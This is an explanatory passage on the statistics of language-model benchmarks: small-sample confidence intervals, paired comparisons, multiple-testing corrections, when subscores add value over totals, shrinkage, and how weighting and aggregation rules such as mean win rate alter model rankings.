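A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is an assumption about how likely each true pass rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, the interval is almost the same as Wilson's.

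| Prompts passed | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 42% to 98% | 40% to 89% | 39% to 89% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 59% to 98% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 72% to 100% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated results. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the usual interval when there are enough prompts.) They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four prompt counts (3, 10, 30 and 100), or 80,000 tests in all, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate.

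With 100 prompts, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was lower with fewer prompts, and a direct calculation under the same assumptions gives about 77% for ten prompts. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% throughout. The simulation favoured the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates from the same distribution the method assumes. When the researchers drew them from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but they generally covered the true rate at least as often as the usual intervals.

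Bootstrapping, which evaluators often use when they don't trust a formula, also did badly. It draws thousands of new samples from the existing results, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the score varies between them. But if the model passed all ten prompts, every new sample also contains ten passes, so the bootstrap interval has zero width as well.

Real benchmarks have slices this small. Bowyer and colleagues point to FrontierMath, which had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. A model that solved all three problems in a category would have a Wilson interval of 44% to 100%. They also recalculated intervals for a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question maths competition. In both, some of the usual intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width.

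Bowyer and colleagues present their paper partly as a correction to Miller, who recommends the usual formula and considers bootstrapping unnecessary in simple cases. Miller's advice assumes a large number of questions, so the two papers disagree less than this suggests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, adds that with 100 questions the usual formula's errors are significant only at very high confidence levels. The choice of formula therefore seldom matters for a whole benchmark, but it matters a great deal for a category of ten prompts, and Wilson's formula takes no more work than the usual one.

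Wilson's formula applies only to pass-or-fail scores. For ratings, the usual small-sample correction replaces 1.96 with a larger number (2.26 for ten prompts). The correction doesn't help if the ratings are bunched at the top of the scale. If all ten answers get 5 out of 5 for clarity, the estimated spread is zero, so the interval has zero width.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other for each prompt and analyse the differences. This removes much of the noise from the prompts, because a hard prompt usually lowers both scores. The variance of the differences is:

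Variance of A − B = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance

Covariance measures how much the two models' scores rise and fall together. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the two sets have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the differences is 1 + 1 − 1, or 1. If the models had answered different prompts, the covariance would be zero and the variance would be 2. Using the same prompts therefore halves the number needed for a given precision.

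To work out how many prompts a comparison needs, an evaluator has to choose two error rates. The usual choice is a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, which statisticians call 80% power. The observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, making 2.80 in all. Since the standard error is the standard deviation of the differences (SD) divided by √n, this gives:

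n = 7.85 × (SD of the differences / gap)²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. The table assumes an SD of 1 point on a 5-point scale.

| Prompts | Smallest gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 785 | 0.1 |

The first figure is slightly optimistic. An exact calculation for ten prompts gives about 1.0. Miller gives a similar example for accuracy, where detecting a 3-percentage-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

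In the just-eval-instruct profiles of Vicuna-7b and Llama-2-7b-chat, five of the axes use 800 prompts, enough to detect a gap of 0.1 if the SD is 1. Vicuna's leads of 0.33 on helpfulness and 0.13 on depth are therefore probably real, at least as the judge scores them, but its lead of 0.07 on factuality could easily be due to chance. If the evaluator split the 800 prompts into eight equal topics, only the helpfulness gap would be large enough to detect reliably within each topic.

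Repeated answers to each prompt help more in a paired comparison than in measuring a single model. Pairing mostly cancels out the difficulty of the prompts, so much of the remaining noise comes from the answers, which repetition can reduce. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. The table shows how large an observed gap has to be to count as significant for two typical models that each solve about half the problems.

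| Method | Gap needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 12 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 |

The true gap would have to be about 1.4 times as large as these for an 80% chance of detecting it. Wang found the same pattern on many tests, but all of them mark answers as right or wrong. The pattern may be weaker for ratings of open conversation, where the judge adds noise.

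Even when two models are compared on the same prompts, a ten-prompt category can reliably show only a large difference between them. If the scores are pass or fail, only the prompts on which the models differ help show which is better. Suppose A passes three prompts that B fails, and they get the same result on the other seven. If the models were equally good, each of the three would be like a coin toss, and the chance that all three favoured the same model would be 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. This chance falls below 5% only when there are at least six such prompts, all favouring the same model. A model therefore has to pass at least six more of the ten prompts than the other for its lead to be significant at the 5% level.

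Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual intervals for paired differences and for clustered questions were also too narrow when there were few prompts. They accept Miller's advice to account for pairs and clusters but recommend Bayesian methods for small tests. These methods can also estimate the probability that one model is better, which buyers often want to know. If A passes seven of ten prompts and B passes five, a simple Bayesian calculation that ignores the pairing gives A an 81% chance of being better. That is probably enough for a buyer who has to choose today to pick A, but not enough for a company to advertise the result as a win.

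### False alarms

In the earlier example with 20 groups of prompts, two equally good models had a 64% chance of appearing to differ in at least one group. A profile with six axes and seven topics has 42 cells, and testing each at the 5% level raises this chance to 88% if the cells are independent. On average, about two cells will show a significant difference even though the models are equally good.

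The cells are rarely independent, because the same response may receive several scores. This lowers the chance of any false alarm, but the average number stays at two, so false alarms tend to come in groups. An unlucky set of medical prompts may make a model look worse on factuality, depth and helpfulness at once. A reader might think the three low scores confirm one another, although they all come from the same prompts.

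The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 42 cells, the gap in each cell must be significant at the 0.12% level, which requires a gap of 3.24 standard errors instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, whether or not the cells are independent, but detecting the same gap takes about twice as many prompts. With an SD of 1, a gap of 0.4 would need 104 prompts in every cell instead of about 50.

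The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It allows some false alarms but aims to keep them to 5% of the differences it reports, on average. The evaluator sorts the cells by p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal, then compares the smallest with 1/42 of 5%, the next with 2/42 of 5%, and so on. The evaluator reports the last cell that meets its limit and all the cells before it. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.02, and none of the later ones meets its limit, this method reports three cells and Bonferroni's reports only the first. The looser method suits a developer deciding which responses to read, since a false alarm wastes only an hour or so. The stricter one is better for a public claim that one model beats another on medical factuality.

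Rankings also need a correction for multiple comparisons, because a ranked list implies many comparisons between models. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a free software library for such tests, reanalysed a public comparison of several models. After correction, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

### Checking the worst cell

Readers of a profile usually look at the lowest score first. That score is usually too low because picking the lowest of several scores favors one that chance has pushed down, just as picking the best of 27 equally good versions of a model favors one that chance has pushed up.

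Suppose a model's true score is 4.0 out of 5 in all 42 cells, and each cell has ten prompts whose scores have a standard deviation of 1. Each cell's average then has a standard error of 0.32. The lowest of 42 independent averages will be about 2.2 standard errors below the true score on average, so the worst cell will score about 3.3. A developer might spend a month on this supposed weakness, test the new version on different prompts and see the score rise to 4.0, even if the work achieved nothing.

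When the cells really differ, the lowest one is more likely to be a true weakness, but its score will still tend to exaggerate the problem. An evaluator can reduce the exaggeration by pooling information across cells. Correcting for multiple tests makes false alarms less likely but doesn't reduce the exaggeration, because a cell flagged by a strict test has usually scored low partly by chance.

The best check is for the developer to collect new prompts of the same kind as those in the suspicious cell and estimate the score from the new prompts alone. Bad luck in the first set doesn't affect the second, so the new score isn't biased downwards. Running the model again on the old prompts isn't enough, because it removes only the luck in the answers and the judging, and the prompts themselves may have been unusually hard for this model. Where new prompts are too expensive, the evaluator can set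 some aside before looking at any results, as Zeng and colleagues did when they checked the weaknesses EvalTree had found. However, setting aside half the prompts makes the standard errors in the first search about 1.4 times as large.

A check like this can be small, because it covers one cell instead of 42. If the developer suspects that a model is half a point worse than a rival on medical factuality, and the SD of the differences is 1, 32 new prompts give an 80% chance of confirming it at the 5% level. A single cell chosen in advance needs no correction. If the developer checks five suspicious cells, the chance of at least one false confirmation can rise to 23%, so the developer should test each cell at the 1% level, which takes about 47 prompts per cell.

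## When a subscore tells more than the total

A model's overall score can be a better guide to how well it answers medical questions than its medical subscore. The subscore covers the right topic, but it is very noisy if it comes from ten prompts. An overall score from 80 prompts is much less noisy, and models that do well in general usually do well on medical questions too.

Exam designers have studied this problem for decades, because people who fail an exam want to know which subjects to revise. Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed a rule that became widely used after a journal published it in 2008. An exam should report a subscore only if that subscore predicts the candidate's true subscore better than the total does. The true subscore is the average that a candidate, or a model on a leaderboard, would get over endless versions of that part of the exam.

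### Reliability

Haberman's rule uses reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the candidates:

Reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Suppose the true scores of the models on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.3. The variances are 0.25 and 0.09, so the reliability is 0.25/0.34, or 0.74. If a buyer looks only at the best models, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the reliability drops to 0.04/0.13, or 0.31, although the prompts and the judge are the same. A reliability figure therefore applies only to the set of models it was calculated for, and a subscore that separates strong models from weak ones may be useless for choosing among the best.

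In a simulation in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the responses differed in quality. A common measure of reliability ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, so a low figure doesn't prove that the judge is bad. Zhu makes this objection to Choi and colleagues, who took a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge.

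### Haberman's rule

A subscore's reliability is also the square of its correlation with the true subscore, so it measures how well the subscore predicts the true one. The matching figure for the total is:

(correlation of true subscore and true total)² × reliability of the total

The correlation accounts for the total measuring something slightly different from the subscore, and the reliability accounts for the noise in the total. A subscore passes if its own reliability exceeds this figure.

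Suppose a ten-prompt medical subscore has a reliability of 0.6, the true medical score correlates at 0.95 with the true total, and the total has a reliability of 0.9. The subscore then accounts for 60% of the variance in true medical scores, while the total accounts for 0.95² × 0.9, or 81%. Someone who wants the best model for medical questions would do better to use the overall ranking, even though most of the prompts behind it are about other things.

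Noise makes the observed correlation between two scores lower than the correlation between their true scores. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (Feinberg and Wainer, 2014) gives an example from an exam for trainee doctors, in which one subscore had an observed correlation of 0.61 with the rest of the exam. The reliabilities were 0.59 and 0.93, so the corrected correlation was 0.61/√(0.59 × 0.93), or 0.82. Two subscores that seem only loosely related may therefore measure nearly the same thing.

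Feinberg and Wainer also offer a shortcut for people who are planning a test:

Value = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × corrected correlation with the rest of the test

"A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value" gives an equation for deciding whether a subscore is worth reporting alongside the total: 1.15 + (0.51 × the subscore's reliability) − (0.67 × its correlation with the rest of the test, corrected for measurement error). The subscore is worth reporting if the result is above 1. With a reliability of 0.8, the correlation has to be below 0.83, and with a reliability of 0.6, it has to be below 0.68. The equation comes from simulated exams, so it may be less accurate for language models.

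### How often exam subscores pass

Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, applied Haberman's rule to 25 real exams. According to *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011), 16 of the exams had no subscore that passed, although several of them reported subscores. The other nine had an average of at least 24 questions per subscore, and only some of their subscores passed. To pass in simulations, a subscore needed about 20 questions and a corrected correlation below about 0.85 with the other subscores.

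A subscore based on many questions can still be less informative than the total. One school test had 55 questions on the meaning of words and 18 on comprehension. The word subscore had a reliability of 0.85, but the total predicted students' true word scores slightly better, at 0.87, because the 55 word questions made up most of the test.

Sinharay and colleagues also show how unreliable a ten-question subscore can be. They divided an exam for future primary school teachers into three short versions, each with ten maths and ten science questions, so that everyone had taken all three. On the first version, 6,035 people scored 4 or lower in science, which put them in roughly the bottom quarter. On the second version, 34% of these people scored above the bottom quarter, and on the third, 49% did. The 6,035 included 384 people who scored 4 in science and 8 in maths, but only 68% of them did better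 in maths than in science on the second version. As the rule would suggest, the total was the better predictor. Science scores on the first version had a correlation of 0.42 with science scores on the second and 0.50 with total scores on the second.

A subscore based on only a few questions can still be reliable if it covers something narrow. Sinharay and colleagues mention a personality questionnaire with 30 subscores of eight questions each, whose average reliability was 0.75. Each subscore measures a single trait, such as anxiety, whereas a subject like maths spans several topics, such as algebra and geometry. An evaluator who can use only a few prompts per slice would therefore do better to define narrow slices and write prompts for them than to divide up an existing test.

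### How many prompts a slice needs

Making a slice k times as long divides its error variance by k and leaves the true variance the same. Putting this into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman-Brown formula, where ρ is the current reliability:

New reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Doubling the ten-prompt medical slice would raise its reliability from 0.6 to 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. To match the total's 0.81, the slice needs about 29 prompts, or 2.9 times its current length, assuming the total's reliability stays at 0.9. If the evaluator lengthens every slice by the same factor, the total improves too, and the medical slice needs about 50 prompts to catch up.

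The number depends heavily on how much the slice differs from the rest of the test. The table is based on a fixed reliability of 0.9 for the total and an assumed reliability of 0.6 for a ten-prompt slice.

| Correlation of true subscore and true total | Reliability to beat | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 29 |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 0.44 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 0.23 | 2 |

The last row shows a limit of the rule. A subscore has to be reliable enough to use as well as better than the total. Two prompts are enough to match the total here only because the total predicts this slice so poorly, and a subscore with a reliability of 0.23 is mostly noise.

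Evaluators can use the same formula to measure reliability. They split the prompts into two halves, score every model on both and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. This correlation is the reliability of a test half as long, and the formula with k = 2 estimates the reliability of the full test. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a test of how well 20 language models monitor their own knowledge, found a correlation of 0.51 between its halves, which gives a full-test reliability of 1.02/1.51, or 0.68.

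The Spearman-Brown formula works only for noise that more prompts can average out. *Agent Evaluation Reliability: More Tasks Won't (Always) Fix An Agent Leaderboard* (2026) separates the effect of task choice from that of the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. If a scaffold suits one model, that model keeps its advantage however many tasks the evaluator adds. The same is true when a judge consistently favours a particular model.

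### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-level questions in eight domains, including maths, chemistry and engineering. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) tests whether the domains measure different abilities. It analyses 29 models' answers to 428 multiple-choice questions without images, excluding another 85 that every model got wrong.

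If chemistry depended on a separate ability, the models that got one chemistry question right would tend to get the others right too, and this pattern would differ from the one for history questions. Sharma and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on these patterns and found that the domain labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the first three components.

Even meaningless labels would explain a little by chance. In 500 simulated sets of results where every question measured a single ability, the labels explained 3.1% on average, and more than 4.2% in only one set in twenty. The figure for the real results is below 4.2%, so it isn't evidence that the domains are distinct.

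A negative result means little if the study was too small to find anything. Sharma and colleagues checked for this problem by simulating models with two or three separate abilities and counting how often their analysis detected them.

| Correlation between abilities | Detected, two abilities | Detected, three abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 79% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

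The study would therefore probably have found clearly different abilities, but not nearly identical ones.

Sharma and colleagues didn't apply Haberman's rule, but their figures allow a rough calculation. The full set of 428 questions had a reliability of about 0.96. If the maths and chemistry questions are as informative as the average question, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.81 for the 78 maths questions and 0.55 for the 22 chemistry questions. The maths subscore would then estimate a model's true maths score better than the total would only if the true correlation between subscore and total were below √(0.81/0.96), or 0.92. For chemistry, the limit is 0.76.

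When a test measures two abilities equally and they correlate at 0.7, each correlates with the total at √((1 + 0.7)/2), or 0.92. So if maths were different enough to justify its own subscore, the difference would very likely have shown up in the study. This supports the researchers' view that the domain subscores don't justify claims about distinct capabilities.

However, another result from Sharma and colleagues suggests that a single ability isn't enough to explain the scores. When they ranked the models by accuracy in each domain, the median correlation between two domains' rankings was 0.43, while a single ability would have given about 0.68. Only 0.6% of the single-ability simulations produced a median that low. They conclude that rankings vary across domains somewhat more than a single ability predicts, and that they can't rule out small differences between domains. Their simulations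 covered only abilities that follow the domain labels. A skill that matters for some questions in several domains might explain both results, but they didn't test for one.

The test was also least precise for the strongest models. Precision fell sharply at the top of the ability range, which included only two or three of the 29 models. The best of these was Claude Opus 4.7, and stronger models have come out since, so the subscores are probably least useful for the models that people most want to compare.

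### Applying the rule to chat

The Humanity's Last Exam result is a reason to be cautious about topic subscores in chat tests, at least when every topic tests the same knowledge and reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten common benchmarks. But all 428 questions have answer keys, and none measures whether a model refuses a dangerous request or writes clearly. Qualities such as safety, or declining to answer instead of guessing, seem to correlate much less with general ability. Subscores for these could pass Haberman's rule with far fewer prompts than a subscore for medical knowledge.

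Chat scores also break one of the rule's assumptions. In an exam, each question counts towards one subscore, so a lucky guess in maths doesn't affect the science score. A chat judge may score the same response on six axes, so one bad answer or a halo effect can make the axes look more alike than they are. Clustered judge errors can also raise the measured reliability. In Zhu's data, independent errors would have given an average reliability of 0.47, but the judge's actual errors, which clustered by question and within responses, gave 0.52.

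An evaluator can avoid much of this by copying the experiment with the short exams. The evaluator splits the prompts in half and checks whether the models' factuality subscores on one half predict their subscores on the other half better than the total does. Using a different judge for each half also keeps one judge's consistent bias from looking like a real difference between models.

Exams usually have thousands of candidates, but a chat benchmark may have only 30 models, so any comparison of a subscore with the total will be uncertain. If the subscore is only slightly more informative in one set of 30 models, the result might well reverse in another. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to use standard significance tests to decide whether a subscore is more informative than the total.

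### How often benchmarks check their subscores

Most language model benchmarks publish subscores, but few test any of their results statistically. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. They recorded 363 that gave scores for particular subsets of the task and 91 that didn't. The true share that give subscores is probably around 80%, but it is uncertain because these counts add up to slightly more than 445, and when two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed on this question only 71% of the time.

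Only 16% of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They didn't count tests of subscores, but the share of papers that check whether a subscore adds anything to the total can hardly be higher. They recommend measuring the parts of a complex ability separately, which is good advice if the benchmark has enough prompts for each part. Otherwise, the extra scores don't give readers more information.

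### Combining a subscore with the total

When a subscore is noisy and the total measures something slightly different, a weighted average of the two often predicts the true subscore better than either does alone. Sinharay and colleagues compared these predictions for the full version of the exam for primary school teachers, which had 30 questions per subject. In the table, 1 would be a perfect prediction.

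| Subject | Subscore alone | Total alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Maths | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only the maths subscore passes Haberman's rule, but the combined estimate is the most accurate for all four subjects.

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls extreme scores towards a more typical value. It is a form of partial pooling, which *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes as a compromise between complete pooling, which treats all the groups as the same, and no pooling, which estimates each group on its own. HUMAINE's statistical model also used partial pooling for its groups of participants.

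Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use this formula for a model's accuracy on one topic:

Estimate = w × slice score + (1 − w) × predicted score

w = A / (A + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the slice score, and A is the variance of the true slice scores around their predictions. The slice score gets more weight when it is precise or when the predictions are poor.

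Suppose a model passes 70% of all prompts but only four of ten medical ones. The evaluator uses the overall 70% as the prediction and knows from other slices that true scores typically differ from such predictions by about 8 percentage points, so A is 8², or 64. At a pass rate of 70%, ten prompts give a standard error of 14.5 points, so σ² is 210. The weight w is 64/274, or 0.23, and the estimate is 0.23 × 40 + 0.77 × 70, or 63%. The model is probably worse at medicine than at other things, but by much less than the raw 30-point gap. If it had passed 40 of 100 medical prompts, w would be 0.75 and the estimate would be 47%.

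Fogliato and colleagues made their predictions with a regression that used information such as the model's results on other topics and its confidence in its answers. They repeatedly drew small samples from large benchmarks and compared the estimates with four small models' accuracy on the full benchmarks. On multiple-choice tests, the average squared error was 30% lower with shrinkage than with raw slice scores, and the improvement was largest for slices of 15 questions or fewer. But on a set of text-generation tasks where most slices were large, the raw scores were slightly more accurate.

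A more recent method uses the data to set how much information to pool across subjects. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates each model's ability in each subject, along with a general ability. A penalty pulls the subject abilities towards the general one. With no penalty, each subject is estimated separately, and with an infinite penalty, all subjects rank the models identically. The method tries several penalties and keeps the one that best predicts answers left out of the estimation.

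Xie and colleagues tested the method on simulated results for 100 models in 18 subjects, with 50 to 100 questions per subject. It estimated the models' abilities in each subject much more accurately than treating each subject separately, at all five levels of difference between subjects that they tried. Complete pooling did about as well when the subjects were very similar and clearly worse when they weren't. However, the simulated data came from the same kind of formula that the method assumes, which gives it an advantage.

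They then applied it to 4,272 models' answers to 13,232 MMLU questions in 56 subjects. In 40 subjects, the ranking of models correlated above 0.98 with the general ranking. The penalty brings the rankings closer together, so these correlations overstate how similar the subjects are. Even so, a few subjects remained different, with correlations of 0.44 for college mathematics and 0.70 for global facts. Forcing all subjects into one ranking made 271 models fall by more than 1,000 places, largely because they did well on questions that didn't fit the common order. About 98% of the models were community-made variants of a few base models, so the exact figures may not apply to today's leading chat models.

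Shrunken scores are harder to explain than raw ones. Sinharay and colleagues note that the public may not like a reading score that depends partly on writing. An AI company could likewise object if its model's medical score fell because of bad answers about code. Shrinkage can also hide a real weakness. If a model does well in general but gives dangerous advice about drug doses, a small set of drug-dose prompts will get little weight, and the model will look safer than it is. An evaluator checking for rare but serious failures should therefore publish the raw score and its interval alongside the shrunken score, and write more drug-dose prompts if the raw score looks bad.

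## How weights and averaging rules change a ranking

Anyone who combines several scores into one has to decide how much each score counts. Test results can't settle this, because it depends on what people value. In just-eval-instruct, where Llama-2-7b-chat finished 0.01 points ahead of Vicuna-7b, the order depends on the weight of safety. Llama leads by 0.40 points on safety, while Vicuna leads by 0.072 on the average of the other five axes. If safety has a weight of w and the other axes share the rest equally, Llama is ahead when:

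0.40 × w > 0.072 × (1 − w)

This is true when w is above 0.072/0.472, or 15.3%.

| Weight of safety | Vicuna-7b | Llama-2-7b-chat | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.449 | 4.424 | Vicuna |
| 15.3% | 4.458 | 4.458 | Tie |
| 16.7% (equal weights) | 4.460 | 4.467 | Llama |
| 30% | 4.482 | 4.552 | Llama |

An average that weights every axis equally still depends on how the designers divided quality into axes. If they had split depth into "completeness" and "detail", and both models had kept their depth scores on each, safety would have been one axis in seven and Vicuna would have led by 4.40 to 4.39. Weighting every prompt equally instead of every axis would have raised safety's share to 20% and slightly widened Llama's lead.

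In *Average Column*, a discussion on the Open LLM Leaderboard's website, a user named DaytonaPhil called the leaderboard's average "statistically invalid" and asked for its removal. The leaderboard's team replied that the tests differed in size, but that it wanted to average over capabilities, so it weighted each test equally. Equal weighting is reasonable, but it rests on a judgment about what matters rather than on a statistical result.

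The 15.3% threshold is also uncertain. If the differences between Vicuna and Llama on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 1 point, Vicuna's lead of 0.072 has a standard error of about 0.035. Moving the lead by one standard error in either direction puts the threshold at 8% or 21%. So even people who agree on equal weights can't be sure which model is better.

### Five rules applied to seven models

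Choosing weights is only part of the decision, because there are several ways to combine the scores. The table below applies five rules to the seven tuned models that Lin and colleagues tested:

- **Plain mean:** average the six scores.
- **Standardised mean:** on each axis, subtract the average of the seven models and divide by their standard deviation, then average the results.
- **Mean win rate:** on each axis, find the share of the other models that a model beats, counting a tie as half, then average the shares.
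- **Minimum standard:** exclude models that score below 4.75 on safety, then rank the rest by their mean on the other five axes.
- **Unbeaten list:** drop a model if another is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one.

| Model | Plain mean | Standardised mean | Mean win rate | Minimum standard | Unbeaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 4.80 | 0.88 | 78% | 4.77 | Yes |
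| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4.79 | 0.71 | 78% | Excluded | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.75 | 0.58 | 58% | 4.71 | No |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 4.67 | 0.41 | 65% | 4.60 | Yes |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 4.47 | −0.57 | 32% | 4.36 | No |
| Vicuna-7b | 4.46 | −0.99 | 22% | Excluded | No |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct | 4.44 | −1.01 | 17% | 4.38 | No |

Standardising the scores keeps the models in the same order as the plain mean but turns Llama-2-7b-chat's tiny lead over Vicuna into a large one. The seven models' engagement scores differ by at most 0.28 points, so Llama's 0.19-point lead on engagement is more standard deviations than Vicuna's 0.33-point lead on helpfulness. With standardised scores, Llama would stay ahead even if safety had a weight of only 2%.

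People usually standardise scores because an axis with widely spread scores would otherwise dominate the average. This is a serious problem when one test runs from 0 to 100 and another from 1 to 5. But standardising also gives the clarity axis as much influence as helpfulness, even though the models differ by at most 0.16 points on clarity. If those small differences are mostly noise, standardising magnifies it.

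The result also depends on which other models are in the table. Lin and colleagues also tested the untuned Llama-2-7b, which scored 1.57 on safety. Adding it raises the standard deviation of the safety scores from 0.15 to 1.10, which makes Llama-2-7b-chat's safety lead count for much less. Vicuna then moves ahead, although neither model's scores have changed.

The minimum standard is the only one of these rules that prevents good answers elsewhere from making up for poor safety. OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after the GPT-4o rollback, saying that problems such as deception could block a launch. The choice of cutoff has a large effect on models close to it. The March version of GPT-4 has the best mean on the other five axes, so a cutoff of 4.70 would put it first. At 4.75 it misses by 0.01 points, a difference that could easily be noise with 200 safety prompts. Once a model passes, a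 higher safety score doesn't improve its rank, which is why Mistral overtakes Llama-2-7b-chat.

The unbeaten list needs no weights. As long as every axis has a positive weight, the model with the highest weighted mean is always one of the three on the list. All three 7B models drop out because Llama-2-70b-chat is at least as good on all six axes. But a user who wants to run a model on a laptop also cares about size, and adding size as an axis would bring all three back. The list grows as evaluators add axes, and it doesn't rank the models that remain. A tiny gap can also determine whether a model stays on the list. GPT-3.5 drops out because the June version of GPT-4 beats it on every axis, but the gap on clarity is only 0.01 points.

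### Mean win rate

Mean win rate became well known through HELM, a framework that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models built to test language models. The measure avoids the problem of different scales because it uses only the order of the models on each test. Its main weakness is that adding a model can change the order of two others.

Suppose model A beats model B on two tests out of three. With no other models present, A has a mean win rate of 67% and B has 33%. The evaluator then adds models C and D, which rank below both A and B on the two tests A won and between B and A on the third.

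| Test | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Test 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Test 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |

A now beats all three opponents on two tests and none on the third, so its win rate is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, still 67%. B beats two of its three opponents on two tests and all of them on the third, so its win rate is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1)/3, or 78%. B overtakes A, although A still beats it on two tests out of three. The new models make B's one win over A count for more because they score between the two on that test.

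The same thing happens with two of the 7B models, Vicuna and Llama-2-7b-chat. Vicuna beats Llama on four of the six axes, so it would lead by 67% to 33% if they were the only two models. With all seven models, Llama leads by 32% to 22% because it also beats most of the larger models on engagement and safety.

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found that the top two models on HELM, one from OpenAI and one from Cohere, swapped places depending on whether the ranking included Cohere Medium, a smaller model. They argue that this is likely to happen often, because companies release models in several sizes. A larger model tends to beat its smaller versions on every test, while a rival beats them only on some. A company could therefore raise its model's rank by submitting many slightly worse copies of it.

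Perlitz and colleagues also studied how HELM grouped its 40 datasets into 16 scenarios, each of which counted equally. To measure how much the ranking depended on the choice of tests, they drew 1,000 random samples of the tests, with repeats allowed, and counted how often two models at the top changed places. This happened 22% of the time with grouped datasets and 14% when every dataset counted separately.

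Grouping can still help if it stops five similar datasets from counting five times. But datasets within the same HELM scenario didn't rank models more alike than datasets from different scenarios did, so grouping by scenario didn't prevent this repeated counting well. Perlitz and colleagues recommend publishing group scores for readers who want them and calculating the total without grouping.

The choice of scenarios affected HELM's ranking much more than the number of questions did. Using a tenth of the questions hardly changed the ranking, while a different set of scenarios could easily have produced another winner. Missing results can also change the order. In one example, a model with win rates of 90%, 90% and 0% averages 60%, but if its developer leaves out the last result, it averages 90% and passes a rival with 80% on all three.

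HELM's software is now in maintenance mode, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. At least one later HELM leaderboard, Stanford CRFM's Arabic leaderboard, reports a mean score.

### Arrow's theorem

A better way of combining rankings might seem to be the answer, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that none can avoid every problem of this kind. His theorem is about elections. For a benchmark, each axis or test acts as a voter that ranks the models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists four conditions that people might reasonably want a rule to meet:

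- It works for any combination of rankings.
- If every axis ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- No single axis always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each axis ranks A against B.

With three or more models and at least two axes, no rule that always produces a consistent overall ranking can meet all four conditions. Mean win rate fails the last one, as the example with C and D shows.

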